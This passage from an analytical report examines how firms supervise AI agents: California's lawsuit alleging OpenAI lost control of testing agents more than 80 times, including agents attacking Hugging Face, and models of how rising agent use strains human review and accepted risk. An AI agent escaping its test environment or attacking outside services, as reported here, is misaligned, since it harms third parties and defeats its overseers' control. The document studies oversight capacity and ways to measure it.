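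That last argument is a legal claim about the same kind of loss as the outsiders' $100. No court has tested these allegations. Even if the state proves that monitoring was inadequate, OpenAI may have believed that its test environment was secure. A company can misjudge the size of a risk in this way even if it expects to pay for all the harm. To show that the incentive influenced OpenAI, the state would need evidence that the company understood the risk and spent less on monitoring because others would bear much of the loss. The agents were also being tested, so the case is only indirectly about firms that put unverified work into use.

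California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law. The state seeks court orders changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of money improperly obtained, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000 across both defendants, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, for instance by counting each misleading statement. The court orders and the surrender of profits could well change the company's incentives more than the penalties would.

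According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. If the public hears about a third of a company's failures, reputation is only a third as strong a deterrent as it could be. In the earlier example without a rival, the business at stake would have to be worth more than $6,000 instead of $4,000. Insurers would also set premiums too low. The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to cooperate with its investigation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

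### Whether firms have held agents back

If these pressures work, we would expect some firms to give agents less freedom because of them. Some firms do restrict their agents, but their reasons are usually different or unclear.

The most direct case is OpenAI, which said in August, according to Xinhua, that it was isolating its tests further, tightening agents' internet access and adding monitoring. California announced its investigation in September and sued in November, so neither can have caused the change. The incident and the prospect of more like it are likelier causes. Fear of liability may have played a part, but the company's statement doesn't show that.

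The engineer at Gusto and the manager at Garner Health have also withheld autonomy by continuing to require human approval for some actions, but many of the losses they are guarding against would fall on their own companies. A firm would take the same precautions even if it cared nothing about outsiders.

A broader pattern fits the theory somewhat better. Catalini and colleagues note that AI first spread in chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. They expect firms to keep paying for expert checks in fields such as healthcare and finance, where failures are expensive for the firm, and to skip them where harm is spread thinly over many people. Agrawal and colleagues observe that medical diagnosis has moved towards people working with better tools rather than full automation. But they attribute this to the value of human judgment. Medicine involves both difficult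 judgments and heavy liability, so either could explain the trend.

The delayed European rules could provide a better test. From December 2027, an agent that screens job applicants will come under Article 14, while a similar agent that sorts sales leads probably won't. Researchers could record how many minutes people spend reviewing each agent's decisions, and how often they overrule them, for a year before and a year after the rules take effect. If review increased for the hiring agent but not for the sales agent, the law would be the likely reason.

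## Forecasting the pressure toward unsupervised operation

The number of agent-hours per hour of human work is rising quickly at AI companies. If it keeps rising, supervisors will run out of time unless each agent-hour needs less attention. This may push firms toward unsupervised operation, depending partly on whether attention is the binding constraint.

### An experiment that could find the limit

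A firm can find the binding constraint by raising one input at a time. Two hypothetical teams each have a supervisor who can review 23 tasks a week and agents whose work is sound 60% of the time. One team pays for enough agent-hours to finish 50 tasks a week, and the other pays for enough to finish 20. The table shows how many sound tasks each team gets after review.

| Change | Agents can finish 50 | Agents can finish 20 |
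|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 12 |
| Twice the agent-hours | 14 | 14 |
| Twice the supervision | 28 | 12 |
| Better model (90% sound) | 21 | 18 |

A better model raises a team's output whether the team is short of agent-hours or human attention, because less of the work it reviews turns out to be useless. A firm can therefore learn little about whether attention is its limit from seeing output rise with each new model. To find out, it has to compare how much output rises when it adds agent-hours with how much it rises when it adds supervision.

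A large firm could do this by randomly assigning its teams to five groups for three months. One group would carry on as before. Each of the others would get a different change: twice the agent budget, a newer model, 20 more hours a week from a reviewer who already knows the team's code, or both the extra budget and the reviewer. Randomising whole teams would avoid the trouble that METR's participants had in timing individual tasks.

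The firm would add up the value of accepted work and subtract the cost of faults found over the following months. It should also plant errors to see how many reviewers catch, because the extra reviewers might check the same work more carefully instead of getting more done. Output would then stay flat while accepted risk fell, and a firm that measured only output would wrongly conclude that attention wasn't scarce.

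Field experiments on AI at work have tended to vary access to the technology instead. Johnston and colleagues describe one from 2025 in which workers received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The tool saved them time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that it changed the amount or kind of work they did.

An OpenAI survey of 101 people comes closer to measuring the relative value of agents and people. Asked a hypothetical question, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team to have frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Someone who prefers six people with agents to ten without must think that agents raise output per person by at least two-thirds. But the choice was between having agents and having none, so the answers don't show how much one more agent or one more supervisor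 would add to a team that already has both.

### Evidence for the other limits

Agents' ability still limits much research work. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents completed unaided 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so part of the gain may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

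Failed attempts also take attention, so the attention needed for each success is the attention per attempt divided by the success rate. The table uses the 1.1 hours per task from the earlier full-review example and OpenAI's success rates, including the two that Udinmwen contrasts for different kinds of work.

| Work | Success rate | Attention per success |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 23% | 4.8 hours |
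| Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 46% | 2.4 hours |
| Checking training runs | 79% | 1.4 hours |
| Complex inference code | 25% | 4.4 hours |

If a person could do a task in three hours, delegating it would waste time at the March rate and save time at the October rate. The break-even point is a success rate of about 37%. Below that, a firm would do better to have its people do the work, however many agents are idle. Firms may therefore run short of supervisors only after agents become good enough to be worth supervising. The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is optimistic when the task is too hard for the agent.

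AI agents can need human help even on tasks that succeed. OpenAI found in its September report that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

How much cost limits agent use depends on who is paying. The median OpenAI researcher's daily agent use, at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, which fits the finding in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. A tight budget can't have been limiting use that quadrupled in two months. But OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own models. For a customer, $2,400 a day is about $50,000 a month per employee, which few firms could afford.

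Computing power for experiments is a separate limit, and OpenAI expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, so the capacity had some value. The shift doesn't show how much, since researchers with free capacity may run experiments that are barely worth running.

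Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than progress in its capabilities does. This extends the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that compares AI with electricity and the internet. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Hiring more people to supervise the agents that propose drugs would produce more candidates but would not shorten the trials.

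Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced, so adding reviewers would only have led to more rejections. Their essay is an outline of a research programme and doesn't measure what limits any particular firm, but the experiment above could test their view by adding a group of teams that receives the authority to release work without another department's approval, but no extra staff, money or models.

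### Why the limit moves

Each of these explanations can be right for a different kind of work. Ability seems to be the limit for inference code. An agent that checks training runs is usually right, so the number of runs probably depends more on computing power. For Danjou's sales emails, the limit was one person's decisions.

The limit also changes over time. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. One bottleneck, troubleshooting broken experiments, has already eased. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with this, but attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them.

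Elsewhere, people may have to do more checking. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. As research agents produce more results, people may spend less time getting experiments to run and more time checking which results are correct.

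### From six agent-hours to sixty

A simple projection shows how quickly supervision could fill the working week. Suppose R agent-hours accompany each human hour, and each agent-hour needs m minutes of attention. Supervision then takes this share of working time:

share = R·m / 60

At Anthropic, R was 6 in August 2026, and meta-work made up 22% of employees' interactive sessions in the spring. If meta-work took the same share of working time and included all supervision, m would be 0.22 × 60 / 6, or 2.2 minutes. The last column of the table shows how far m would have to fall to keep supervision to half the week.

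| Agent-hours per human hour | Share of the week at 2.2 minutes | Minutes allowed at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22% | 5.0 |
| 14 | 51% | 2.1 |
| 24 | 88% | 1.25 |
| 60 | 220% | 0.5 |

Meta-work is an imperfect measure of supervision, so the true figure could be quite different. If supervision takes 10% of the week, m is one minute, and a ratio of 24 to 1 would take a comfortable 40% of the week. If it takes 50%, m is five minutes, and the same ratio would require two working weeks of supervision every week.

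The 2.2 minutes looks low compared with the earlier example, in which a supervisor spent 66 minutes on a two-hour agent task, or 33 minutes per agent-hour. At that rate, a supervisor could keep fewer than two agents busy. Even without review, specifying tasks and answering questions took 10.5 minutes per agent-hour, which would fill the supervisor's whole week at a ratio of about 5.7 to 1. Anthropic's employees must therefore give their agents longer jobs for the same attention, or skip more of the supervision than the example allowed.

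Attention per agent-hour probably also varies a good deal within the company. PyTorchKR, a Korean developer forum, reports that Anthropic's research organisation ran 19 agent-hours for each human working hour. At 2.2 minutes per agent-hour, supervision there would take 70% of the working week. But no group spent more than 29% of its time on meta-work, which at 19 to 1 would mean at most about 0.9 minutes per agent-hour. The 19-to-1 ratio and the 29% share come from different months, so this is only a hint that researchers already spend less than half as long on each agent-hour as the company as a whole.

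It is hard to judge how soon R might reach 24 to 1. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August and 5.7 per researcher in October. If the two measures are comparable, R was doubling about every 2.3 months. At that rate, it would rise from 6 to 24 in under five months and to 60 in under eight. If it doubled every six months instead, it would take a year to reach 24 and 20 months to reach 60. Two measurements are a weak basis for a trend, and most firms are far behind OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues treat OpenAI as an indication of what use might look like elsewhere once few obstacles to adoption remain.

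If a firm held m at 2.2 minutes and supervision at half the week, attention would become the binding constraint and R would stop rising just below 14. To raise R further, the firm would have to spend less attention on each agent-hour.

### Three ways to need less attention

Suppose R rises to 60 and supervision takes half the week, so m has to fall from 2.2 minutes to 0.5. For simplicity, assume supervisors spend all of this time checking work, and that fully checking one agent-hour takes 4.4 minutes. They now check a random half of the work, but could then check only about 11%. Assume also that each agent-hour has a 0.2% chance of a serious error costing $5,000, which makes the expected loss $10 before any checks, and that a check catches 70% of errors.

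The firm could do this by using agents that make a tenth as many errors, by using better automated checks that stop 80% of errors before a person sees the work, or simply by checking less.

| | Agent-hours per human hour | Attention per agent-hour | Accepted risk per agent-hour | Accepted risk per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 2.2 min | $6.50 | $39 |
| More reliable agents | 60 | 0.5 min | $0.92 | $55 |
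| Better automated checks | 60 | 0.5 min | $1.84 | $110 |
| Less checking | 60 | 0.5 min | $9.20 | $552 |

Usage logs would look the same in all three cases, with ten times as many agent-hours and less than a quarter of the attention for each. Most published measures of adoption would also look the same. For example, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share could keep rising whether or not the supervision was careful.

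Accepted risk is ten times higher in the worst case than in the best. It rises even with more reliable agents, because there is ten times as much work that can go wrong. To keep accepted risk at $39 per human hour, errors would have to fall about fourteenfold.

Forecasts of agents' ability usually assume much lower reliability than unsupervised operation requires. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task that agents can complete half the time, and found that it had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR also publishes a stricter version based on an 80% success rate. If an agent is equally likely to fail at any point in a task, one that completes six-hour tasks 80% of the time can reach 98% only on tasks of about half an hour. The horizon could therefore reach a full working day while most of that day's work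 still needed checking.

Automated checks may also catch less than the example assumes. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the best AI reviewer accepted 45% of wrong changes. If automated checks stopped only 55% of errors, accepted risk would be about $250 per human hour. People also have to maintain the checks and deal with false alarms, and that time comes out of the same half-minute.

A firm can start checking less immediately by changing a setting, with no new technology. The pressure to do so depends on how fast R grows compared with the other two improvements. Suppose better agents halve the attention needed per agent-hour every seven months, matching METR's original trend. If R doubles every 2.3 months, the hours needed for supervision still double about every three and a half months, and automated checks would have to make up the difference. If R doubles every six months, the two trends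 nearly cancel out. A firm can therefore avoid most of the pressure by slowing the growth of its agent use, but it may lose business to rivals that don't.

### What past forecasts suggest

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

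Forecasts of how much people would use AI were more accurate than some forecasts of what it could do. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that organisations change more slowly than models.

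Many of the forecasts missed for the same reason, so the misses are not independent evidence. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's own forecasts often fell between the faster and slower trends. Anyone who forecast this way would have been too low on nearly every question.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described an unusually rapid takeoff. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

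Published forecasts of agent autonomy are mostly about ability. METR predicted in a 2025 paper that within a decade, agents would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks, even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that goal slips as much as Todd found company leaders' forecasts did, it could take up to 54 months from September 2026 instead of 18, delaying it to early 2031. OpenAI also specifies that this researcher will work under human supervision, so it could meet the goal without any increase in unsupervised operation.

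Progress may also be speeding up. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models have recently been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, though it had not run a controlled experiment. If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor, they would double in a little under four months, which is still slower than agent use seems to have grown at OpenAI.

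This record supports fair confidence that R at the leading AI companies will pass 24 by the end of 2027, since doubling every six months would be enough. It supports much less confidence about ordinary firms and provides almost no evidence about accepted risk. In the example, a forecaster who knew exactly when R would reach 60 would still have to choose between $55 and $552. A serious accident could also interrupt the trend. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

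### Signs that would tell the paths apart

Two measurements would separate the three paths. One is how many errors agents make before anyone or anything checks their work. The other is how many planted errors the firm's people and automated checks catch before release. In the example, they would come out like this:

| | Agents' errors per 1,000 agent-hours | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 35% |
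| More reliable agents | 0.2 | 8% |
| Better automated checks | 2 | 82% |
| Less checking | 2 | 8% |

A firm needs to measure both the share of planted errors it catches and how often its agents make errors. The catch rate alone can't distinguish a firm that checks less because its agents have become more reliable from one that simply checks less, since it is equally low in both cases. The agents' error rate can make that distinction, but it can't show whether automated checks have improved, because better checks don't change how many errors the agents make.

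Planting errors takes fairly little effort, but measuring the agents' own error rate takes time. Thoroughly checking a random sample of 3,000 agent-hours of work, at 4.4 minutes per agent-hour, would take reviewers 220 hours. They would find about four serious errors if the agents had not improved, and probably none or one if errors had fallen tenfold. For a company with hundreds of engineers, 220 hours is little time to spend finding out whether errors have fallen.

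Intervention rates are an easier sign to track. OpenAI already estimates both how often people step in and how often agents succeed on tasks whose outcome it can determine. If interventions fell while success held steady or rose, agents would probably have become more reliable, but if success fell too, people would probably be neglecting work that still needed them. However, tasks with a clear outcome are the easiest to check, so neglect could begin on other tasks without affecting the figures.

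Follow-up requests could help with those other tasks. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request required more expertise. If follow-ups later became rarer only on routine requests, the scientists would probably be getting more selective about what they check. A fall on the most demanding requests would be more worrying. However, better answers would also reduce the need to follow up, and scientists may test a result in the laboratory without mentioning it to ChatGPT.

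Adoption data could also show R levelling off at firms that could afford more agent-hours and had plenty of worthwhile work for them, even as models kept improving. That would probably mean the firms had kept up their checking and reached the limit of their attention. Adding reviewers at some of them would test this by showing whether R rose again.
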